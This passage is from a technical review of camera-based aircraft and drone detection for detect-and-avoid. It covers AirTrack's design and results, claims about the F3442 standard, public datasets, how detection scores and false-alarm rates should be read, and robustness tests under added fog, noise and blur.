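Many detectors lose fine detail early because they first shrink the image to 640 by 640 pixels, and then successive groups of layers halve the resolution several more times. An aircraft 14 pixels wide in a 2,448-pixel image is less than 4 pixels wide after the first step. Even the finest output grid often has only one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels of the shrunken image, so the aircraft fills less than half a cell's width. Shrinking also blends the aircraft's pixels with the background, which further reduces its already low contrast. *UAV-DETR* (2026), a design for spotting small drones, aims to preserve fine detail without the heavy computation of large networks.

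Box matching is too strict for small objects. Most detectors compare boxes by intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common rule counts a value of at least 0.5 as a match. Moving a 40-by-40-pixel box one pixel right and one pixel down leaves a value of 0.91. The same shift leaves a 4-by-4 box with 0.39, which counts as a miss. Training with this rule penalises good detections, and a tracker that uses it loses targets between images. *UAV-DETR* adds the Wasserstein distance to its training. This measure treats each box as a smooth blob and calculates how far one blob must move and stretch to become the other, so it is useful even when the boxes do not touch. *Toward Efficient Detection and Tracking for Tiny Airborne Object* (2025) relaxes the matching rule in its tracker for the same reason.

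Background pixels also far outnumber aircraft pixels in the training images. If an aircraft covers ten pixels of a five-megapixel image, a network that labels everything as background will be right about 99.9998% of the pixels, so the training program has to give the aircraft pixels extra weight.

### AirTrack, step by step

Ghosh and colleagues designed the AirTrack detector, whose claimed ranges appeared in the previous section, to address these problems. Its input is two successive greyscale images at their full size of 2,448 by 2,048 pixels.

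The first network aligns the two images by estimating the optical flow between them, which is how far and in which direction each part of the scene has shifted. It uses only the lower middle of the image, since the sky has little texture to match, and ignores low-confidence estimates. AirTrack then uses the flow to remove the ownship's movement. Ghosh and colleagues created three quarters of the training examples by warping images artificially, so they knew the exact flow. The detector receives both aligned images rather than their difference, so it can still find an intruder that has not moved.

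The detection network, HRNet, processes a high-resolution version of the scene alongside coarser ones that supply context. It outputs a grid of 306 by 256 cells, one for every 8 by 8 pixels of the original image. For each cell, it estimates how likely an aircraft's centre is to be there, the centre's exact position in the cell, the size of its bounding box, its shift since the previous image and the logarithm of its distance. The peaks in the map of centre scores, called a heatmap, are the detections. Because training compares heatmaps, it doesn't treat a good detection as a failure when the box is slightly misplaced.

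A formula called focal loss balances the few aircraft against the many empty cells. If p is the network's score for a cell, the penalty is:

for a cell with an aircraft's centre: −(1 − p)^α log p

for any other cell: −(1 − h)^β p^α log(1 − p)

Here h is the training heatmap's value for that cell, which falls from 1 at the centre to 0 a short distance away, and α and β are constants. Suppose the network gives 0.01 to each of about 78,000 empty cells and only 0.1 to the cell with the aircraft. Without the extra factors, the empty cells contribute about 790 to the total penalty and the aircraft cell contributes 2.3. With α set to 2, a common choice, the empty cells contribute 0.08 and the aircraft cell 1.9, so training concentrates on the aircraft.

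AirTrack then takes a 512 by 512 pixel crop around each of the four highest peaks and runs a second, usually larger detection network on the crops, which are small enough for that network to examine closely. Over a town, though, four roofs could produce higher peaks than a faint intruder, and the second network would then not process the intruder.

A separate network, the false-alarm classifier, takes a small crop around each remaining box and classifies the crop as aircraft or false alarm. Ghosh and colleagues trained it on the detectors' mistakes. It is quick to retrain when a new region produces new kinds of false alarm, and it lets the detectors run at a low threshold.

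Finally, AirTrack links detections over time by using the estimated shift to work out where each object was in the previous image. A Kalman filter smooths the track: it predicts the next position, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. AirTrack also estimates the time until closest approach from the growth of the box:

time to closest approach = interval / (√(new area / old area) − 1)

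If a target's bounding box grows from 10 by 10 to 11 by 11 pixels in one second, the estimated time to collision is 10 seconds. If the detector makes the second box half a pixel too small, the estimate doubles to 20 seconds. The estimate is therefore sensitive to small box errors for the targets where early warning matters most.

### AirTrack's results above and below the horizon

Ghosh and colleagues report results for each background, with and without the false-alarm classifier. The last column scales them to an hour of video from one camera taking 10 images a second.

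| Background | Classifier | Recall | Precision | False alarms per image | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon | Off | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.0122 | 439 |
| Above the horizon | On | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.0012 | 43 |
| Below the horizon | Off | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.0175 | 630 |
| Below the horizon | On | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.0026 | 94 |

The classifier is worth using because it removes 90% of false alarms above the horizon and 85% below it, while reducing recall by only 4 and 2 percentage points, respectively. But it can only reject boxes, so it cannot recover the 62% of below-horizon targets that the detectors miss. Improving recall requires better detectors or better images.

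The hourly figures count boxes, so one rock that passes the classifier in 50 successive images adds 50 to the count but may cause only one false alert. The number of needless manoeuvres, which the table does not give, could therefore be much lower.

AirTrack outperformed general designs on a mixture of held-out recordings and the researchers' own flights. With its classifier, it had a recall of 0.46 and 0.0018 false alarms per image. YOLOv5, a popular general detector trained on the same dataset, had a recall of 0.33 and 0.0987 false alarms per image. Siam-MOT, which detects and tracks together, came closer, with a recall of 0.43 and 0.0050 false alarms per image. All three used a confidence threshold of 0.5, which may not suit them equally, but AirTrack did better on both measures.

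The recall of 0.46 counts very distant aircraft that the ownship does not need to avoid yet, so it is less of a concern for a safety system than it sounds. In 96% of encounters, AirTrack tracked the intruder for at least three seconds before it came within 2,000 ft (610 m).

### The claim to meet F3442

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that AirTrack satisfies the F3442 standard for two types of drone, because its probability of track stays above 95% out to 700 m. In his thesis on the same work, *Vision-based Aircraft Detection and Tracking for Detect-and-Avoid*, Ghosh (2022) likewise limits the claim to drones that fly and turn fast enough, but the evidence supports a narrower claim.

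According to the researchers, the standard does not specify how to calculate the probability of track, so they used recall in each range interval. Recall is calculated over single images, so it does not show how the misses are distributed among intruders. A recall of 95% could mean that AirTrack misses one image in 20 of every intruder, or that it misses one intruder in 20 altogether. The second case carries a much higher risk of collision, because a tracker can easily fill in occasional missed images but cannot track an intruder that is never detected.

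The figure also pools all backgrounds, and only 19% of the targets in the dataset are below the horizon. If the mix is the same at short range, AirTrack could detect only 74% of the below-horizon targets within 700 m and all of the rest, and still reach 95% overall. The published curve doesn't give the actual below-horizon rate, which might be higher.

Several other margins are thin. One of the two types of drone needs a range of 703 m, which the researchers round to 700. AirTrack's overall angular rate error is 0.85 degrees per second against a limit of 0.9, so individual errors probably exceed the limit quite often. The median distance error meets the 15% limit, but up to half the estimates could exceed it. The researchers compared their results with the standard's table of ranges but did not simulate a risk ratio for this detector.

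The researchers flew the system on a Cessna and on a drone with a helicopter coming towards it. A detection range of 700 m is plausible for a light aircraft or helicopter against clear sky, but they have not yet demonstrated it against farmland.

### Longer clips and attention

AirTrack compares two images. Other designs give the network a longer clip so that it can learn how aircraft move. *TransVisDrone* (Sangam, Dave and colleagues, 2022) does this with a transformer, a type of network built on an operation called attention. For each place in an image, attention calculates how closely other places resemble it, turns those similarities into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information from those places. Comparing every place with every other would be too slow, so TransVisDrone applies attention within small blocks that span up to five images.

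Using three images taken over time instead of one modestly improved detection on Amazon's Airborne Object Tracking dataset, which AirTrack also used. Average precision (mAP for a single kind of object) rose from 0.69 to 0.73, and recall rose from 0.63 to 0.67. On easier videos of small drones, going from three images to five added almost nothing.

Sangam and colleagues also report only 0.000437 false alarms per image, or about 16 an hour at 10 images a second. They can hardly have used the same threshold for this figure as for their headline recall of 0.72 and precision of 0.82. The rate implies about 85 false boxes in 194,193 images, and a precision of 0.82 would then mean fewer than 400 correct ones. They do not report recall at the stricter threshold, so the low false alarm rate is little evidence of the detector's usefulness. In a test of 175 close encounters, the network detected the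 intruder continuously for three seconds in 82. AirTrack's 96% looks far better partly because its tracker can fill gaps, whereas one missed image breaks a run of raw detections.

*GL-DT* (Liu, Plotegher and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to measure movement directly. Its network compares each position in the current image with nearby positions in the previous one, then averages those nearby positions using the attention weights. For a spot now at position 10, if position 12 in the previous image gets a weight of 0.8 and position 10 gets 0.2, the average is 11.6, so the network registers a shift of 1.6. GL-DT searches the whole scene until it has a stable track, then switches to windows of 300 by 300 pixels around each predicted position. It returns to the whole scene at intervals or when it loses the target. Guo (2024) describes an earlier detector that also switches from global to local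 search and runs in nearly real time on a small onboard computer.

GL-DT saves computation by shrinking a 1,920-pixel-wide image to 640 pixels for its global search, and it enlarges its local windows to the same size. A 14-pixel target is therefore under 5 pixels wide during the global search and 30 pixels wide in a local window, after the system has located it. This helps the system follow a drone but not find one early. AirTrack instead searches at full resolution from the start.

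Designers still disagree about whether detectors should use motion. Lyu (2023) objects in *A Real Time and Lightweight Method for Tiny Airborne Object Detection* that optical flow takes too much computing, and that both flow and background subtraction perform badly when the camera moves fast. *YOLOMG* (2025) combines a map of moving pixels with the ordinary colour image. The motion map would be nearly blank for an aircraft on a true collision course against distant sky, so the network would have to rely on the colour image. *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026) compares images over two time intervals to separate the camera's movement from the target's, but its targets are people and vehicles on the ground.

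Transformers also do well on single images. *Aircraft Detection* (2026) compares three recent detectors on a simulated dataset of more than 72,000 images. DETR, a transformer, had the highest mAP, at 94.2%. Simulated images have cleaner backgrounds and more predictable noise than real ones, so this score is not comparable to AirTrack's.

Sangam and colleagues show a drone that their network found against vegetation, but they do not report separate scores above and below the horizon. Their higher average precision may therefore come mostly from drones seen against the sky, so it does not show whether longer clips would close AirTrack's gap between 0.63 and 0.38.

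### Estimating distance from a few pixels

The ownship must also estimate its distance to the intruder, but a single camera measures only the intruder's apparent size. With ViSafe's lenses, an airliner with a 34 m wingspan is 14 pixels wide at 5.5 km, the same as a Cessna 172 at 1.8 km. A network can narrow down the distance by recognising the type of aircraft, but an image 14 pixels wide shows little detail. AirTrack's distance estimates get noticeably worse beyond about 1.2 km.

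In *DroneDAR*, Peterson, Mayers and Han (2026) study the problem for small drones. Their network receives a crop of the image together with the box's area and proportions. A layer called a gate multiplies each image feature by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the box's measurements, so the network can rely less on the crop when the box is tiny. They trained and tested the network on *LRDDv3* (2026), a collection of drone images taken at up to 200 m, with boxes as small as 12 pixels in area.

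The average error was 32.4 ft (9.9 m), compared with 36.0 ft (11.0 m) for their reconstruction of an earlier network. For drones within 100 ft, the average error was 15.2 ft. That is more than 15% of any distance in that range, so it would exceed F3442's limit for distance estimates. The standard concerns much larger aircraft at much longer ranges, but the comparison shows that the method is far from accurate enough for avoidance.

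The test was also easier than real use because Peterson and colleagues gave the network the dataset's labeled boxes instead of a detector's. Some of the network's large errors came from cases where even the labeled boxes were inaccurate. A much larger network barely improved the result, and enlarging the crops from 220 to 512 pixels made it slightly worse overall. The researchers think the small crops hold too little information for a larger network to use. They do not separate the results by background, although clutter would probably make the boxes less accurate.

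In *Vision-based Non-Cooperative Intruder Detect and Avoid using Deep Learning Techniques*, Dadkhah Tehrani, Weintraub and colleagues (2026) use a detector to pass the intruder's position in the image to a second network, which learned by trial and error in simulation which manoeuvre to choose. The system does not estimate distance, which removes one source of error, but they have shown it only in simulation, and the second network still depends on the detector finding the intruder.

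### Dividing up the computing

Every remedy for tiny targets takes computing. Sangam and colleagues measured what resolution costs on videos of small drones, using a powerful workstation graphics card:

| Image size (pixels) | Average precision | Recall | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 24.6 |
| 800 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 57.1 |
| 640 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 87.7 |

At the smallest size, the network misses 16% of the drones instead of 9%, but it runs three and a half times as fast. At that size, it processed 33 images a second on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer that a drone can carry.

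A finer output grid also slows detection. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for small objects on the ground that adds an output grid of 160 by 160 cells for a 640-pixel image. On a Jetson Orin Nano, it takes 41.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 31.2 for the smallest standard version of the same detector. The difference is mainly due to the larger grid moving more data through memory. The modified detector processes 24 images a second at 11.4 watts.

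One of AirTrack's images has 12 times as many pixels as a 640-by-640 image. If processing time grew in proportion, this detector would process about two full-size images a second, so a drone with six cameras would process one image from each camera every three seconds. An intruder closing at 87 m/s covers 260 m in that time. Careful engineering recovers some of the lost speed. AirTrack ran at 5.3 images a second on its onboard computer, and at 66.8 after Ghosh and colleagues converted it with TensorRT, a program that optimises a trained network for Nvidia's chips. That would be about 11 images a second for each of its six cameras.

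The designer must trade off detection range, recall, false alarms and processing load. Processing images at full resolution finds intruders earlier but allows fewer images per second, which leaves a tracker less evidence to combine. Requiring more images before an alert removes false alarms but shortens detection range. A lower threshold raises recall but gives the false-alarm classifier more crops to process, especially over busy ground. James and colleagues, in their work on detection above the horizon, mention adjusting the threshold to the difficulty of the scene. Over farmland that would probably mean a higher threshold, which would further reduce recall where it is already lowest.

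## Choosing test data and reading the scores

Ghosh and colleagues found AirTrack's weakness below the horizon by scoring targets above and below it separately. Many published scores combine the two, and some test sets contain so few faint or cluttered targets that separate scores would mean little. Readers need to know what a test set contains to judge a detector by its score.

### Checking for faint targets and clutter

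A dataset's description may mention haze and busy backgrounds without giving the amount of either. Testers need to know how many separate encounters have an intruder against the ground, how many take place in poor visibility, and how many combine the two. They also need labels that identify those encounters. To measure false alarms, they need long stretches of footage over busy ground with no target.

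None of the four datasets compared below labels contrast, so the tester must measure it. One way is to average the brightness of the target's pixels and of a ring of background around them, then divide the difference by the ring's average. Dividing the same difference by the spread of brightness within the ring gives the signal-to-clutter ratio. These measurements take more work than sorting targets by whether they appear above or below the horizon, but they separate easy from hard cases better. Some backgrounds below the horizon, such as a calm lake, are almost plain, and broken cloud above it can be full of specks the size of a distant aircraft.

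Loose bounding boxes make small aircraft seem larger and lower in contrast than they are. In Amazon's dataset, annotators could not outline very small targets tightly, so they marked them with circles 3 or 8 pixels in radius. A radius of 3 gives a box of 6 by 6 pixels. If the aircraft fills 4 of those 36 pixels, averaging over the whole box cuts its measured contrast to a ninth. The tester should measure contrast using only the aircraft's own pixels, and should calculate its size in the image from its wingspan and distance.

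File format also affects low-contrast tests. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so against a background at level 128, a contrast of 0.04 is a difference of only about five levels, which video compression can erase. Amazon stored its images in a lossless format, so they suit these tests better than ordinary phone footage.

### Amazon's Airborne Object Tracking dataset

Amazon's drone delivery division released its dataset in 2021 for a competition on AIcrowd, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. According to AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, two aircraft with cameras flew planned encounters, and Amazon cut the recordings into 4,943 sequences of about two minutes. They total 164 hours of greyscale video, at 2,448 by 2,048 pixels and ten images a second.

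AWS's download page for the *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset* lists 5.9 million images, of which 3,306,350 contain no airborne object. That leaves about 2.6 million labelled images with an average of 1.3 bounding boxes each, or 3.3 million boxes in total. Ghosh and colleagues mistakenly report that total as the number of labelled frames. The empty images amount to 92 hours of video in which any detection is a false alarm.

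The targets cover 4 to 1,000 square pixels. Half of the distances to the planned aircraft are between 600 and 2,000 m, which suits the ranges in F3442. But 80% of targets are above the horizon, 19% are below it and 1% are on it. Visibility is good in 69% of sequences, medium in 26% and poor in 5%. If poor visibility is equally common above and below the horizon, only about 1% of targets are below the horizon in poor visibility.

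Even that 1% is hard to isolate, because the published label format has a field for the horizon but none for visibility. All the flights took place in good daylight, so the dataset cannot test a detector at dusk or at night.

### How the challenge scored detectors

AIcrowd's main benchmark used two measures:

encounter detection rate = encounters detected in time / all valid encounters

false alarms per hour = tracks with at least one false box / hours of video

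In a valid encounter, a planned aircraft comes close to the camera and stays within 700 m for at least three seconds. The detector must track the aircraft for at least three seconds, either before it comes within 300 m or during the first three seconds of the encounter. A false track counts once however long it lasts, because it might trigger one needless manoeuvre. AIcrowd ranked only entries with at most 0.5 false alarms an hour.

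The scoring program tolerates some error in the position of small boxes. A trial run in shivam's guide for entrants, *Evaluate your predictions locally (validation flights)*, shows that the program enlarges boxes smaller than 100 square pixels to that size and accepts an intersection over union above 0.2. Two 4-by-4 boxes offset by one pixel in each direction therefore score 0.68 instead of 0.39.

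Dmytro Poplavskiy won the competition, according to *1st Workshop on Airborne Object Tracking (AOT)* (2021), the page for a session at the computer vision conference ICCV. His best entry detected 95.1% of encounters with 0.30 false alarms an hour. The runner-up detected 83.5% with 0.46. The organisers' Siam-MOT model detected 72.8% with 0.61, which was over the false-alarm limit.

The test was small. Every detection rate on AIcrowd's final leaderboard is a multiple of 1/103, which implies 103 encounters, of which the winner missed five. His false alarm rate implies four false alarms in about 13 hours. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with a result, is 89% to 98% for his detection rate and 0.08 to 0.78 false alarms per hour, so his true rate of false alarms could be above the limit.

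The leaderboard does not separate results by background. If the test had the same mix as the whole dataset, about 20 of the 103 encounters were below the horizon. All five misses could be among them, which would make the detection rate there 75%.

A real drone may also need an earlier deadline. At 70 m/s, the fastest closing speed in the dataset, an aircraft first detected at 510 m is still 300 m away three seconds later, so the detector passes, but the drone then has just over four seconds before impact. Ghosh and colleagues measured AirTrack's 96% rate against a stricter deadline of 2,000 ft (610 m), so it is not directly comparable with the winner's 95.1%.

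### Three other datasets

Martin and colleagues recorded how the approaching aircraft looked in each sequence of the collision-course dataset. It appeared as a dark dot, a pale dot or a flashing light, and sometimes changed from one to another. They replaced the usual dark-spot filter with one that responds to both dark and bright spots. In some sequences, the landing lights became visible through cloud or haze before the aircraft did, so a detector may do worse on an aircraft flying without them.

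The 15 sequences vary little in weather. Twelve show clear sky, and Martin and colleagues filmed all twelve within about an hour on one morning. They filmed the other three, which have cloud or haze, the day before, so a detector's results in those conditions depend on three approaches by one aircraft. The files give only the target's approximate centre, partly interpolated between hand-marked images, so they cannot be used to score the size of a detector's bounding boxes.

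*TartanAviation* (Patrikar, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) contains images collected over 14 months from fixed cameras at a regional airport near Pittsburgh. ADS-B broadcasts from aircraft within 8 km triggered the recordings. The images include snow, rain and mist, and 12.4% of them have visibility below 10 miles (16 km). Air near that threshold is still fairly clear. By Koschmieder's law, a target 700 m away in 16 km visibility keeps 84% of its contrast against the sky. A tester interested in haze would need to use the accompanying airport weather reports to select images with much lower visibility.

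For small drones, *LRDDv2* (Rouhi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) offers 39,516 images with city, grass, sky and water backgrounds. Most of the drones cover 50 pixels or fewer. The distances reach only 350 ft (107 m), about five seconds from impact at a closing speed of 20 m/s. LRDDv2's successor, LRDDv3, reaches 200 m. *Vision-Based Anti Unmanned Aerial Technology* (Ding, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative, ARD-MAV, with 60 videos of drones filmed from other drones against complex backgrounds. Its smallest target measures 6 by 3 pixels at 150 m.

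| Dataset | Size | Targets and range | Backgrounds | Weather information | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4,943 sequences, 5.9 million images | 4 to 1,000 square pixels; mostly 600 to 2,000 m | 80% above the horizon, 19% below | Visibility shares for the whole set | No night; no visibility label per target; distance for planned aircraft only |
| Collision course | 15 sequences, 55,521 images | One aircraft type, approaching from 3 to 6 km | Clear sky, cloud and haze | Short description of each sequence | Two days; camera on the ground; no boxes |
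| TartanAviation | 550 sequences, 3.1 million images | Airplanes and helicopters within 8 km | Mostly sky, viewed from the ground | Airport weather reports | One airport; aircraft without ADS-B do not trigger recording |
| LRDDv2 | 39,516 images | Small drones, mostly 50 pixels or fewer, up to 107 m | City, grass, sky and water | Sunny, clear, cloudy or rainy | Short range; distance for about a fifth of images |

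Testers should check such details in each dataset's own documentation. For example, Rouhi and colleagues list the Amazon dataset as having no distance information, but its labels include distances to the planned aircraft.

Of the four, only Amazon's dataset shows full-size aircraft from the air at useful ranges, both above and below the horizon. It is the best starting point for testing detect and avoid, but testing in haze over farmland would still require new recordings.

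### How the mix of backgrounds changes the score

Overall recall is the recall for each background, weighted by its share of the targets. For AirTrack without its false-alarm classifier (0.63 above the horizon, 0.38 below), a test set with 80% of targets above the horizon gives an overall recall of:

0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.58

With 20% above the horizon, it is:

0.2 × 0.63 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.43

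The detector is the same in both cases. A better detector could even get a lower overall score. A detector with a recall of 0.65 above the horizon and 0.45 below it would beat AirTrack on both backgrounds, but its overall recall on the second mix would be 0.49, lower than AirTrack's 0.58 on the first.

Ghosh and colleagues report an overall recall of 0.48 without the classifier. Their recalls of 0.63 above the horizon and 0.38 below it average to 0.48 only if about 40% of the targets are above the horizon, half the share in Amazon's dataset. The overall figure includes their own flights, which may explain the difference, but they do not state the mix. Readers therefore cannot use the 0.48 to predict performance elsewhere.

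Each operator can estimate what share of intruders it will meet above and below the horizon, then use the separate recall figures to recalculate overall recall for that mix. An intruder lower than the ownship usually appears below the horizon, so a drone flying near the ground will meet most light aircraft above the horizon, while an air taxi cruising higher will meet more of them below it. The same approach works for visibility and target size if the test report gives recall for each condition.

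### Counting encounters instead of images

Successive images of one intruder are nearly identical because the aircraft, the haze and usually the background stay the same. A detector that misses the intruder in one image will probably miss it in the next, so a thousand such images provide far less evidence than a thousand separate encounters.

Shivam's trial run shows how much the choice of unit matters. It scored the organisers' Siam-MOT detector on two flights of two minutes each, with a very high confidence threshold of 0.985:

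| What the program counted | Detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Labels of planned aircraft within 700 m | 268 of 272 | 98.5% |
| All aircraft labels | 348 of 1,424 | 24% |
| Aircraft labels of 200 square pixels or less | 4 of 99 | 4% |

Treating the 272 labels as independent would give a confidence interval of about 96% to 99.6%. They come from two encounters, and for two successes in two attempts the interval runs from 16% to 100%. Statisticians estimate how many independent samples a set of related images is worth with this formula:

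effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) ρ]

N is the number of images, m is the number per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between results within an encounter, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. With 272 images, 136 per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent images is about 4.

Related images also cause problems when a developer splits data into training and test sets. Amazon cut long recordings into two-minute sequences, so a single approach can span two of them. If a random split put one sequence in each set, the network would be tested on an aircraft and background it had trained on. AIcrowd prevented this by keeping each day's recordings either entirely in the training data or entirely out of it.

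Recall per image does not show how misses are spread among intruders, so it can rank a less safe detector above a safer one. A detector that finds each intruder in 60% of the images showing it will detect every intruder at some point, but it scores lower than one that finds 85% of intruders in every image and never detects the rest.

Image-level recall and the encounter detection rate can be similar or very different, depending on which images are counted. One of Poplavskiy's entries found the planned aircraft in 85% of images where it was within 700 m, and detected 91% of encounters. AirTrack had a recall of 46%, which also covers much more distant aircraft, and detected 96% of encounters.

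### Faint targets that annotators miss

Annotators can label only the aircraft they notice. Martin and colleagues had a person choose the first image in which each aircraft was visible, and they warn that the aircraft may have been in view earlier. AIcrowd counts an aircraft as visible only if an annotator labelled it, so an intruder that no annotator noticed cannot count as a miss, even if it was dangerously close.

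Suppose 100 intruders pass within range and annotators notice 90. A detector finds 81 of those 90, and 3 of the 10 that nobody noticed. Its reported recall is 81 out of 90, or 90%, but its true recall is 84 out of 100, or 84%. The test also counts the three extra detections as false alarms, which penalises the detector for finding real intruders.

An independent record of each aircraft's position can reveal some of these gaps. Patrikar and colleagues used ADS-B to calculate where each aircraft should appear in the image. AirTrack generated candidate boxes, and a program rejected those more than 100 pixels from a calculated position. People then checked the remaining boxes image by image and added boxes for visible aircraft that AirTrack had missed.

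The faintest aircraft are still unlabeled, but testers can now count them by listing the images in which ADS-B puts an aircraft in front of the camera and checking which have no label. They can also see how the unlabeled share grows with distance or haze. Some unlabeled aircraft will be behind cloud or trees, so the count is an upper limit on how many aircraft a perfect detector could find beyond the labeled ones.

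The program may reject a correct box around an aircraft that does not broadcast, which is the kind a camera most needs to find. AirTrack's suggestions may also steer annotators towards aircraft that AirTrack detects easily, which would bias comparisons in its favour. Rouhi and colleagues likewise used the YOLOv5 detector to suggest some of their boxes, which people then corrected.

### What a test report should state

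A test report should give the encounter detection rate and false alarms per hour for each background, and the detection rate for each band of contrast, pixel size and visibility. It should define those bands in numbers, because "poor visibility" could mean 1 km or 8 km. The developer should set the confidence threshold before the test and keep it the same throughout. Otherwise a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate over farmland might come from different thresholds.

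Each rate needs its count and a confidence interval based on encounters. For example, a report might state that the detector found 17 of 20 intruders (85%, interval 62% to 97%) against farmland in 3 to 5 km visibility. For more complicated measures, the tester can randomly draw as many encounters as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After several thousand rounds of this, the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval. If many encounters share a day, drawing whole days is safer.

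To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 95% of intruders in a given condition, a tester needs 59 independent encounters without a miss, or 93 with one miss. Dividing background, contrast, size and visibility into three bands each gives 81 combinations, which would require 4,779 encounters at 59 per combination. No developer is likely to fly that many, so the tester has to choose the few combinations that matter most for the intended operation, such as a small, pale aircraft against fields in haze.

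The report should list any combination without encounters as untested. In shivam's run, neither flight included an encounter entirely below the horizon, and the program printed the result as "0 / 0 = 0.000". A reader who saw only the 0.000 would conclude that the detector had failed every time.

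## Testing under changed weather, light and places

A test set contains only the weather, light and places that its makers filmed, but an aircraft in service will encounter others. To measure how much accuracy the detector loses in those conditions, testers start from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. They usually test each condition separately, then in combination, and then look for failures that nobody anticipated.

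### From a list of conditions to a test plan

Test conditions need numerical limits. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) defines a domain for a camera that finds runways. The aircraft must be between 280 m and 6,000 m from the start of the runway, within 3 degrees of its centreline, and on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. It may bank by up to 30 degrees at the far end of the approach but only 10 degrees near the runway. The weather must be good, and the runway must have the usual painted stripes at its threshold. With limits like these, a program can check whether any image with a known camera position belongs to the domain.

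Each condition then gets its own slice of the test set. Ideally the slices differ only in that condition, so the haze slice would show the same type of aircraft over the same countryside as the clear-air slice. If all the hazy recordings come from one valley, the haze score partly reflects how well the system performs over that valley's terrain.

A detector can do well in each condition separately and still fail when two coincide. In the earlier examples, haze alone or dark ground alone left the intruder at 700 m with an apparent contrast above 0.1, but the two together reduced it to 0.04. A detector that needs a contrast of 0.1 would miss the intruder only when both were present, so testing haze only against the sky and dark ground only in clear air would not reveal the failure.

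The number of possible combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. Five conditions with 6, 5, 4, 4 and 3 possible values give 1,440 combinations. A common compromise is to test every pair of values from different conditions together at least once, which takes at least 30 tests in this example. This can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

Testing just beyond the limits is also useful, because haze can thicken after take-off. Bougacha and colleagues marked 8,178 runways in their test images as slightly outside the domain because some angle or distance exceeded its limit, but by no more than a factor of two. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain found 4,632 of them, while one trained on examples from both inside and outside the limits found 7,808.

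On runways inside the domain, the second detector's mAP was 0.87, compared with 0.97 for the first. Most of that drop comes from the scoring, which counts a correctly detected runway just outside the domain as a false alarm. The researchers propose a score that selects, after detection, the outside runways that give the best result, and by that score the two detectors are nearly equal. This score is fairer for comparing detectors near the boundary, but too generous for judging whether a detector meets a requirement.

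### Adding noise, blur and fog to clear images

Filming every condition is slow, so researchers often disturb clear images with software. In *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, He, Ding and colleagues (2023) did this with DOTA, a set of overhead images labelled with 15 kinds of object, including ships, vehicles and bridges. They trained eleven detectors on clear images and tested them on 19 kinds of disturbance, each at five strengths. To measure robustness, they averaged each detector's mean average precision (mAP) over all 95 disturbed versions and divided that average by the detector's mAP on the clear images.

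The detectors kept between 52% and 60% of their clear-image score. The losses depended heavily on the disturbance, and also on the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image. These are the mAP scores of one detector, RoI Transformer, with two backbones of similar size:

| Disturbance | ResNet50 backbone | ConvNeXt-T backbone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.64 | 0.69 |
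| Fog | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Zoom blur | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Zoom blur, which smears the picture outwards as if the lens had zoomed during the exposure, reduced performance the most. Few drones would produce it, because their lenses have a fixed focal length. Noise had the second-largest effect, and it matters more in practice because cameras collect little light at dusk, which makes their images noisy. The overall average gives zoom blur the same weight as fog, so a developer should recalculate it with weights that suit the intended operation.

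In the table, ConvNeXt-T, a newer design than ResNet50, scores slightly lower than ResNet50 on clear images but much higher in fog, low contrast and noise, so clear-image scores are a poor guide to robustness. ConvNeXt-T averaged 0.48 across all the disturbances, the same as Swin-L, a transformer with seven times as many weights. This makes ConvNeXt-T attractive for a small onboard computer. Larger transformers did better than smaller ones in the same family, but making the ResNet deeper did not help. Size may not fully explain Swin-L's advantage over smaller transformers, because it was also trained on a larger collection of general images before DOTA.

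ReDet was the most robust of the eleven detectors with the standard ResNet50-type backbones. Its features rotate with the object, so a lorry parked diagonally produces the same description as one parked straight. This suits overhead images, where objects point in every direction. It would probably help less with a forward-looking camera, because other aircraft usually appear upright in its images.

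In a separate test, He and colleagues copied clouds from 30 satellite scenes onto the clear images. The detectors kept 79% to 86% of their score, largely because each cloud covers only part of an image and detections elsewhere barely change. Where clouds covered the image, the network was less confident about real objects and produced more false detections. The clouds reduced detection performance more for small vehicles than for planes.

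Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, also added fog, rain and snow to DOTA. YOLOv5 came first in all three conditions, followed by YOLOv3 and a Swin Transformer. These models also lead on clear images in the same order, so the ranking may reflect general accuracy more than resistance to weather. YOLO detectors find objects in a single pass. He and colleagues instead got their highest scores from detectors that first propose regions and then classify them, but they did not test YOLO and found that the two approaches lose a similar share of their score.

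More recent work has extended the method to detect-and-avoid tasks by applying seven kinds of disturbance to Amazon's air-to-air recordings. These recordings match the task more closely than DOTA, whose images were taken from above and mostly show objects that appear larger than a distant intruder would. The DOTA percentages are therefore not forecasts of performance on an aircraft 700 m away.

### Why added haze differs from real haze

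The fog in the DOTA tests is a random cloudy pattern blended over the whole picture, regardless of distance. This has a limited effect on realism in overhead images, where everything on the ground is roughly equally far away. But a forward-looking camera may have a hedge 100 m away and a hillside 3 km away in the same picture, and real haze obscures the hillside much more than the hedge.

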